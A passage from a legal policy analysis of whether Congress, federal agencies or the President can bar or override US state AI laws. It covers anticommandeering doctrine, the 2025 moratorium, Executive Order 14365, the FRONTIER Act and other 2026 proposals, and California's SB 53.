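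The justices gave several reasons for the rule. Dividing power between two governments protects individual liberty. Voters can tell whom to blame when Congress regulates people directly, but not when a state acts on Congress's orders. And Congress should have to pay for its own programmes, because otherwise it has little reason to weigh their costs.

*Murphy* also set out two requirements for valid preemption. The federal provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and it must regulate private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. Lower courts now treat these requirements as the test, as a federal district court did in *United States of America v. State of California et al*.

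The Supreme Court said that the airline act passes this test, even though Congress wrote it as an order that no state may "enact or enforce" certain laws. The wording did not matter because, in substance, the act gives airlines a federal right to engage in certain conduct "subject only to certain (federal) constraints". The betting statute gave nobody a federal right to take bets, and instead forbade the states to lift their own prohibitions.

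Congress has never enacted a broad ban on state AI law, but the moratorium proposed in 2025 has prompted a dispute over whether such a ban would be legal. Critics rely on a sentence in *Murphy* holding that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors, not the States". The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their laws without regulating AI companies. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Court as having held that Congress may not bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme for the private actors in it. On this reading, the airline act is valid because airlines remained subject to federal rules, whereas the moratorium would have freed AI companies from state laws without placing them under any federal constraints.

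Goodman argues that the moratorium was not preemption at all. She adds that some scholars doubt whether even the narrow ban on internet taxes would survive *Murphy*. Hung objects that the moratorium would have nullified state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law.

Another objection applies only to a ban on new laws. Suppose California forbids students to use AI to write essays, Congress then bans new state AI laws, and Montana tries to adopt California's rule. Using AI to write essays would stay illegal for students in California and legal for students in Montana, so it is hard to see what federal right all Americans have gained.

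That example comes from *Moratoria After Murphy*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website in which Jared Riggs, then a third-year law student, tries to answer all these objections. Riggs thinks a broad ban with no federal standard would be a bad idea but constitutional. He argues that a preemption clause can give people a right not to be subject to state laws of a certain kind. The airline act already works like this. It protects airlines from state laws that relate to fares, but gives them no general right to set fares as they like, so a state could still punish an airline that charged passengers different fares according to their race. Similarly, the Constitution's protection of religious exercise shields believers from laws that single out religion, but does not let them break speed limits on the way to church. A moratorium would give AI companies and users a right not to be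 subject to state AI laws passed after a certain date, even if older laws differed from state to state.

Riggs also argues that Congress can preempt state law without first regulating. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal scheme was too limited. Congress can create rights without building a regulatory system around them, as it did in 1866 when it gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. Riggs imagines Congress overriding state drug labels and setting federal ones, then repealing the federal ones but keeping the override. The override did not command the states before the repeal, and it is hard to see why repealing rules for drug companies would turn it into a command.

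Riggs attributes the widespread belief in the requirement to how courts read statutes that have no preemption clause. In those cases, judges look at how thorough the federal scheme is to infer whether Congress meant to exclude the states. That inference is unnecessary when Congress has written its intention down.

Riggs's reading is stronger, at least for state laws that restrict private companies. *Murphy* allows Congress to preempt by conferring rights, and the critics' reading would give that language little effect. The betting statute also kept New Jersey's residents bound by a prohibition their legislature wanted to repeal, whereas an AI moratorium would free people from state restrictions. The Court's reasons for the rule fit a moratorium less well too. States would pay nothing to administer it, and Congress would struggle to hide its responsibility, although people harmed by AI might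 still blame state officials who could no longer act.

Congress has also granted immunity without regulating. In 2005 it barred most lawsuits against gun manufacturers over crimes committed with their guns, and it created no new federal safety regime. A federal appeals court in New York upheld that law in 2008 against the objection that it commandeered the states. The judges stressed that Congress had imposed no affirmative duty on the states, but the ruling has been weaker support since 2018, when the Supreme Court rejected the distinction between requiring states to act and forbidding them to. The gun law is still an example of the drafting Riggs recommends, because it gives immunity to private parties instead of addressing a prohibition to states.

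The argument does not work for everything the 2025 moratorium covered. Goodman mentions a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and local rules that use data to decide which buildings to inspect first. These rules direct a government's own staff, and no private company needs a right to be free of them. Applying the moratorium to them would have dictated how states run their own offices, which is close to what the anticommandeering rule forbids. The Supreme Court avoided a similar problem in 2004. Congress had overridden state laws that prohibit "any entity" from offering telephone service, and the Court refused to apply the statute to a Missouri law that barred the state's own cities from offering it. Judges would probably look for a way to read a federal ban on AI regulation just as narrowly.

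A ban must also meet *Murphy*'s other requirement, that it rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress. Goodman questions what gives Congress authority over software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. Her objection is probably too broad, because the Supreme Court held in 2005 that the commerce power reached even marijuana grown at home for the grower's own use, reasoning that such growing affects the national market. The moratorium also covered only systems that had entered interstate commerce. Still, in a footnote to *Montgomery*, the Court expressly left open where Congress gets the power to override state rules on purely in-state freight brokerage. Thomas also wrote in *Monsanto*, in an opinion no other justice joined, that the pesticide statute probably exceeds the commerce power in many applications.

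No court has settled the main question, because federal judges decide disputes over existing laws and the Senate removed the moratorium before it became law. Most earlier preemption statutes left some federal regulator in charge, so a company could defend them without relying on Riggs's theory. A test would probably begin when a state sued an AI company and the company claimed immunity.

Congress could also avoid the question by imposing a few disclosure duties on AI developers. Critics read *Murphy* as blocking a ban that puts nothing in place of state law, but even on their reading, it sets no minimum for how much Congress must regulate. Those few duties might therefore be enough to support a broad override.

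### Federal money, agency rules and presidential orders

Congress can ask states to give up their AI laws in return for money. A state that accepts a condition has made a choice, so the anticommandeering rule does not apply. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the leading case, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said that the spending must serve the general welfare and that the condition must be clearly stated, relate to the purpose of the money, and not require states to do anything unconstitutional. It added that some offers might be so large that they amount to compulsion, but South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

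In the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act, seven justices held that Congress had made states a funding offer that left them no real choice. Congress had told states to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, to many more adults or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which could have been more than 10 percent of a state's budget.

In 2025 the Senate considered tying an AI moratorium to broadband funding. A condition on a new, modest grant would probably not count as coercing the states. The link between the condition and the funding is harder to defend, because a state's rules on AI in hiring have little to do with laying cable, whereas the drinking age had an obvious link to road safety. Funding conditions also cannot guarantee a national rule, because states can turn the money down. California, the state companies complain about most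 often, could afford to do so.

Congress can also lawfully put pressure on states by letting each one choose between running a programme that meets federal standards and leaving the job to federal officials. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a surface mining statute that did this. Congress could do the same for AI, but it would have to write standards and pay federal staff to enforce them in any state that declined to run a programme.

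Federal agencies can also override state law if Congress has given them authority over the subject, as the banking regulator did with its 2004 rule on mortgages and the EPA did by approving Roundup's label. An agency cannot block state laws on a subject it has no power to regulate. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally, partly on the ground that it lacked authority for them, and tried to stop states from adopting similar rules. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that part of the order in 2019 because the FCC could not forbid states to regulate a practice that it lacked the power to regulate itself. California then enforced its own law.

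The same reasoning would make it hard for an agency to impose an AI moratorium. The agency would need a statute that covers AI companies, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Thomas doubts whether agency action can preempt state law at all. He wrote in *Monsanto* that the Supremacy Clause mentions the Constitution, federal laws and treaties, and that only Congress and the President together can make a law. He also accepted that companies should probably not have to obey state rules that contradict binding federal ones, so he was not proposing to end agency preemption entirely.

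A President cannot preempt state law by order alone. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts reopen criminal cases, even to carry out an international court's ruling. The Court restated the principle in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured in a 2016 suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, had sued a military contractor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber, a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor. The lower courts dismissed the suit because it arose from combat, but the Supreme Court let it proceed by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, quoting an earlier case, wrote that there is "no federal pre-emption in vacuo", meaning that the right or restriction that displaces state law has to come from the Constitution or a valid statute.

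Thomas acknowledged a narrow exception for a few "uniquely federal interests". A company that builds military equipment to precise government specifications can sometimes escape a state suit over the design. The exception might protect a company that trains a model to the Pentagon's exact requirements, but not one that makes its own choices. *An Encouraging Signal About Federal Preemption* (2026), a post about the case on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, concludes that the Trump administration will generally have to point to a specific statute to defeat state climate laws. The administration is in the same position with state AI laws.

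The President has more power to displace state law in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that executive agreements with Germany and other countries displaced a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies, although the Senate had never approved the agreements as treaties. An international agreement on AI might have some of the same effect, but the Court has since described that line of cases as narrow. Otherwise, the executive order of December 2025 could only direct federal officials to use powers they already had, such as suing states.

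### Striking down state laws without Congress

Even when Congress has done nothing, judges can strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate trade. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause, because the Supreme Court infers the limit from a power that Congress has not used. Its firmest rule is that a state may not discriminate in favour of local businesses over outsiders, for example by requiring AI companies to store their data within the state.

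Judges may also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This is the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case about packing cantaloupes. A state law can also fail if it conflicts directly with the laws of other states. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudflaps. Nearly every other state allowed straight ones and Arkansas required them, so a truck could not cross both Illinois and Arkansas without changing its equipment.

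*Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, a post by Vanderbilt law student Farlow, argues that this doctrine might block state AI laws even though Congress declined to. Farlow accepts that none of the significant state AI laws discriminates against outsiders, but he thinks that together they could create a patchwork burdensome enough to fail the *Pike* test. He also relies on a 1989 ruling that bars states from regulating trade wholly outside their borders.

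His second argument has been much weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small enclosures. Californians buy about 13 percent of the pork eaten in the United States, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so the law mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The pork producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, but argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected that rule. Many state laws have such effects, and the Court explained that the older cases had been about states protecting their own consumers or producers at the expense of those in other states.

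Five justices voted to dismiss the producers' claim under the *Pike* test, but for different reasons. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade. The other four justices would have let the claim continue, and Barrett agreed with them that the alleged burden was substantial. The test therefore survives, and a company with strong evidence about its costs could still bring a case.

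An AI company would face much the same obstacles as the pork producers. A developer that trains one model for the whole country may find it cheapest to follow California's rules everywhere, but after *Ross* that effect alone does not make the rules invalid. Farlow's patchwork argument would also be hard to make in court, because a judge normally weighs one state's law at a time, and the burden he describes comes from all of them together. A developer would have a stronger case if state laws contradicted each other, as they did over mudflaps. If one state required a model to refuse a request that another required it to answer, and the company could not tell where its users were, a court might well intervene. Duties to publish safety policies rarely conflict, since a company can usually meet them all by publishing more. A state law that regulated sales between outsiders with no connection to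 the state would also be vulnerable, but most state AI laws apply to companies that do business with the state's residents.

A company that wins such a case still gains less than it would from a moratorium. The ruling removes one law, usually after years of litigation, and leaves the state free to pass a better-drafted one. Congress can also override the ruling by authorising state laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. The Supreme Court requires Congress to make its consent unmistakably clear, and Congress has not done so for state AI laws. The Senate's vote only removed a ban from a bill, so it did not provide that consent, though Farlow calls it ironic that judges might strike down AI laws that the Senate had just voted to protect.

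## The federal proposals to bar or override state AI laws

Since May 2025, members of Congress, the White House and one AI company have drawn up more than ten plans to limit state AI law. Congress had passed none by early December 2026. The plans differ in which state laws they would stop and for how long, but they differ most in the federal rules they include in return, and the first plan included none.

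### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The House approved its moratorium on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Section 43201(c) of the budget bill, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, would have blocked enforcement of any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI or automated decisions. The drafters used a 2020 federal statute's definition of AI, which covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including spam filters and chatbots.

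Shortly before the vote, the House limited the moratorium to systems that had "entered into interstate commerce", which excluded little, since most commercial software crosses state lines. It also exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. A state could therefore have kept a law that made it a crime to publish a faked recording of a candidate, but might have lost one that only let the candidate sue.

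Senate Republicans were trying to pass the moratorium through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Provisions in such a bill have to change federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does neither by itself. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore linked the ban to federal money for broadband networks.

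Alvarez (2025) gives a history of these drafts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the ban. Cruz's first version mentioned the broadband programme only in passing and would have bound every state, whether or not it took new money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, and Cruz rewrote the text to tie the ban more clearly to the funds. The bill added $500 million to a programme of $42.5 billion. Alvarez argues that the condition would probably have applied to the whole programme, so a state that declined the new money might still have put its existing grant at risk.

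Cruz also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez points out that the Senate version might have blocked a Utah statute that extends the crime of possessing child sexual abuse material to images made with AI. Nobody had argued that such laws hold back the AI industry. They were at risk because the drafters started with a ban on regulating a whole technology and then tried to list every exception.

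Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years. It exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on children's safety online and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if they did not unduly burden AI. Companies could therefore have challenged even these laws. Blackburn soon turned against the amendment. Until Congress passed its own protections for children and for privacy, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

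On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and then passed the budget bill without it. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Alvarez opposes the ban but attributes its defeat to bad drafting and the constraints of reconciliation, and says the vote does not show that nearly every senator opposes limits on state AI law. The quick return of the idea supports that reading. But Blackburn wanted federal protections first, so a better-drafted ban without them would not have met her objection.

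### The second attempt, autumn 2025

In September 2025 Cruz published a legislative framework that again included limits on state law. He also proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let federal officials suspend federal rules that AI companies identify as obstacles. Together the two would have loosened both state and federal regulation. The same month Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) in the House. It combined a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws with a requirement for a federal plan to keep American leadership in AI, but that plan would not need to include any rules for companies.

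Outside reconciliation, supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats. They tried to attach the ban to the annual defence bill. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again offering language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, and Trump publicly endorsed the idea. The attempt failed within two weeks. On December 2, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), House majority leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban. He added that Republicans were still looking for other places.

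### The executive order of December 2025

Nine days later, on December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for one national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones" and said that until Congress wrote it, the administration had to check the most onerous state laws. Since a president cannot cancel a state law by order, he assigned tasks to federal officials.

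The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the task force should consider. Trump required the list to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category may matter more for advanced AI, because the state laws on its dangers rely heavily on making developers publish information.

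The order also directed Commerce to declare states with onerous AI laws ineligible, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", for money left over after building networks under the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use in June. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify for those grants by signing an agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. These agreements would in effect impose a moratorium in each state that signed.

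Two independent commissions also received assignments. The chairman of the FCC was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The deadline for doing so ran from the publication of Commerce's list, so a late list would delay the FCC too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when its statute overrides state laws on AI outputs.

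The theory behind the FTC assignment starts from the federal law that forbids companies to deceive consumers. If a state forbids AI systems to treat protected groups differently, as Trump said of a Colorado law, and a developer can comply only by making its model give false answers, the developer would have to deceive its customers to obey the state, so federal law would displace the state rule. The theory's weak point is its assumption that the developer has no honest way to comply. The developer might, for instance, stop using the model for a particular decision, or correct a model whose answers were inaccurate to begin with. An FTC policy statement would also not bind a judge who disagreed.

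Trump listed exceptions for child safety, for AI computing and data centre infrastructure, and for states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions appear in the part of the order about future legislation, and limit only what the president's advisers could recommend to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one.

The order has led to more activity than actual displacement of state laws. AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists the Justice Department's creation of the task force among the actions that followed, but states kept passing AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025. The order's most concrete result came from its instruction to recommend legislation, which returned the question to Congress.

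### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress replace state AI rules with uniform federal ones and override state laws on AI developers' liability, without creating a new agency to write rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported. The proposal would also have shielded developers from lawsuits, required no licences for training material, and barred the government from intervening in AI content. The technology industry praised it. Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats, but the parties had not agreed on what a national rule should contain.

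Liability law is the part of state law that depends least on foresight. An injured person can sue over a danger that no legislator had thought of, and a court can decide whether the company was careless. An agency can also respond to new dangers if it has the power to write rules. A federal law that overrode state liability without creating such an agency would weaken the response through the courts and put no other in its place. Its uniform rules would still apply, but they would cover a new danger only if Congress had anticipated it or passed another law.

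### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

The next proposal was bipartisan and followed a change in the politics of AI safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. Before then, he writes, Trump officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new models. Days later, on June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four other members, two from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

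The draft would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a company does before it deploys a model, including setting training goals, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The exceptions protect generally applicable laws, existing remedies under judge-made law such as negligence, and any law on activities after deployment. States could still regulate a hospital's or an employer's use of AI, but they could not set the safety tests a model must pass before release.

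The draft defines deployment in two ways. For the federal duties, a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party, while the section on state law requires only that the company make it "available for use". A state could argue that a company deploys a model once its own staff start using it, and that state rules on risky internal use therefore survive. A company would answer that the drafters meant release to customers. The difference matters because companies can use their most capable models internally for months before selling access to them.

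In exchange, the draft would impose substantial federal duties on frontier developers, which it defines as companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, including by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

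Private auditors, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would check whether these companies follow their plans and whether the plans are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Auditors would have seven days to report new information that undermined an earlier favourable finding. If a developer's violation created an imminent catastrophic risk, auditors would refer it to the Justice Department, which could seek fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the audit reports and bring the same cases in place of the department, but would have to wait if the department sued first. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) puts the center's funding at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

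The ban and the audits would both end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Companies would want to keep the ban and safety advocates would want to keep the audits, so both sides would have a reason to negotiate again. None of the earlier temporary bans on regulation gave both sides such a reason. The spaceflight ban, for example, could be extended without the companies giving anything up.

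The draft's main weakness is that its federal duties apply only to frontier developers, while its ban on state rules covers the development of "any artificial intelligence model". Suppose a firm with $20 million in revenue trains a small model to predict which patients need intensive care. The firm would have no duties under the frontier rules, and no state could regulate how it trained or tested the model. The Food and Drug Administration might regulate the finished product, but for many other small models the draft would bar state rules without putting federal ones in their place. Bullock calls the draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety up to that point, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption is so sweeping.

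Other critics objected to the exchange itself. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the floor that state laws now provide into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state before the release. Obernolte and Trahan replied in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, that much of the state work was serious but that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". They also argued that only a law written by both parties would survive a change of government.

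### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced a revised version on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill left out the June draft's chapters on jobs, education and research. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft.

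The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size, measured over three years. Every company that trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also have to publish a risk plan, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

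The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Journalists' summary of the June draft did not include this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one without warning if there was no time to give it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. A company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

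The same section also restricts the federal government. The Commerce procedure would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders by other agencies. But if the Secretary of Commerce misjudged a danger, other federal officials could not restrict the model because of that danger, even if an existing statute would otherwise let them.

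The clause on state law is narrower than the June draft's. It lists three subjects, all related to catastrophic risk: developers' disclosures, outside audits of developers, and incident reporting. States could not adopt or enforce requirements on these subjects that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Exceptions protect generally applicable laws that do not target developers, laws on the use of AI, laws protecting children, and states' own purchase and use of AI.

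The bill does not define "new." The word could cover any obligation a state creates after the bill becomes law, which would leave today's state laws in place, or any obligation beyond what federal law requires. The sponsors intend the broader reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill also bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which supports that reading. But a judge relying on the ordinary meaning of "new" could reasonably decide that a law from 2025 does not impose a new obligation in 2027, and a summary from one sponsor's office would carry little weight against the text. Adding a sentence that names the affected laws or gives a cutoff date would settle the question.

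A smaller uncertainty is whether the FRONTIER Act would block lawsuits. The June draft expressly protected remedies under judge-made law, but the Act's exceptions do not mention them. If a family sued a developer for failing to warn of a catastrophic risk, the developer might reply that a verdict would impose a new duty to disclose, much as Monsanto argued about its weedkiller label. The family would probably win that point, because negligence law applies to everyone, not only to AI developers. Licensed auditors would have firmer protection, because the bill gives them immunity under state and federal law if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, unless the victim proves wilful misconduct.

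The table applies three of the proposals to invented state laws. The answers follow the most likely readings of the texts, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Invented state law | House moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords must tell applicants when AI screens them | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Developers of any model must publish a summary of its training data | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed, unless the summary concerns catastrophic risk |
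| Frontier developers must publish plans for catastrophic risk | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, if "new" includes existing laws |
| Nobody may release a model that has failed the developer's own weapons test | Blocked | Blocked | Probably allowed |
| Anyone who defrauds a customer must pay damages, with or without AI | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The fourth row shows a gap that the sponsors may not have intended. A state could not require a developer to disclose its test results or hire an auditor, but it might still be able to prohibit the release of a dangerous model, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. The state might then have the power to ban a model without the information it needs to decide when to do so. Its attorney general could still opt in to the federal reports, which would provide some of that information.

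The clause on state law is narrower in subject, but it has no end date. The federal duties could also come to cover fewer companies. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that company could fall outside the federal duties. States still could not regulate it on the three subjects, because the ban covers developers of every size, and only Congress could correct this.

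Companies would have up to a year after enactment to publish their first risk plans and complete their first audits, but the clause on state law has no such delay. This could leave a further gap of up to a year in which states could not enforce their own requirements and the federal ones had not yet begun. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal counterpart takes effect.

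Even so, the revision won over some sceptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, had worried about the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption and its auditing rules. AVERI's interest in auditing may explain some of the enthusiasm, but Purser also said the text still needed improvement.

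### Senate talks and rival drafts, autumn 2026

In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks, wrote that the bill would apply to the most advanced models, and named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. The bill would override state law and impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

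The senators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described the talks as concerned with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, while the House bill also lists cyberattacks and loss of control. If the final text overrode state laws on every AI risk but set federal duties only for biological and nuclear threats, most of what states regulate would have no federal counterpart. The senators had not published any text by mid-September, so the breadth of the override remained the main unknown.

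Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not one of the three and publicly objected. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought the dispute suggested the bill would be hard to pass, but still called it the most likely route to action that year. By October Cantwell had her own framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, gave her framework a mixed review and insisted that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides state law.

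Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was circulating its own bill in Congress when Politico published the confidential text on October 16, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's text weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Anthropic is known for supporting safety rules, so its trouble drafting the clause suggests how hard it is to separate the laws that a federal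 standard replaces from those it leaves in place.

Two House proposals in November would instead set minimum federal rules and keep stricter state laws. One came from Trahan, who had co-written the June draft. The other came from Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. This approach would remove the need to decide which state laws to spare, but companies would still face different requirements from state to state, which supporters of a national rule most want to end.

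The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. A bill can still pass in the last weeks of a Congress, as the derivatives act did in December 2000.

### From a bare ban to an exchange

| Proposal | Limits on states | Federal rules in exchange | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcing almost any AI law for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
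| Cruz's Senate versions, June 2025 | Much the same, linked to broadband money; later cut to five years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions aimed at "onerous" laws | None; FCC to consider a disclosure standard | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Override of state AI rules, including developer liability | Uniform rules, no new agency | Recommendation to Congress |
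| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | No laws specifically on model development for three years | Risk plans and licensed audits for large frontier developers | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk; no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Introduced in the House |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
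| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Override of some state laws | Outside evaluation; blocking through a court | Company promised to revise it |
| Trahan, and Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, November 2026 | Stricter state laws stay | Federal floor | Proposed |

In 2025 supporters of preemption wanted states to give up their AI laws without a federal standard in return. By the summer of 2026 the leading bills offered one. The change came partly from the need for Democratic votes in the Senate and partly from alarm over models such as Mythos. The exchange is still uneven in the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of these bills, because its limits on states would be permanent while its federal duties would start later and cover fewer companies. A few amendments could fix these faults, whereas the House moratorium had no federal standard to amend.

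## What state laws do about advanced AI, and what a ban would remove

States regulate many uses of AI, but few of their laws apply to the companies that train the most capable models. California and New York passed the first two that do, and Illinois followed in 2026. Each law requires a developer to publish its own plan for preventing a catastrophe, follow that plan, and report serious incidents to the state. None requires a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

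### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold that the federal drafts later adopted. Its heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

These large developers have to publish a safety framework. It must explain how the company decides that a model has become capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what the company will do at that point, and how it protects its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The statute defines catastrophic risk much as the June 2026 federal draft does, except that the harm must come from a single incident. According to Brookings, a think tank, the company must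 review the framework every year. The state does not judge whether the framework is adequate, but it can penalise a company that fails to follow it.

Every frontier developer, large or small, also publishes a report when it releases a new model. Large developers send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use of their models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

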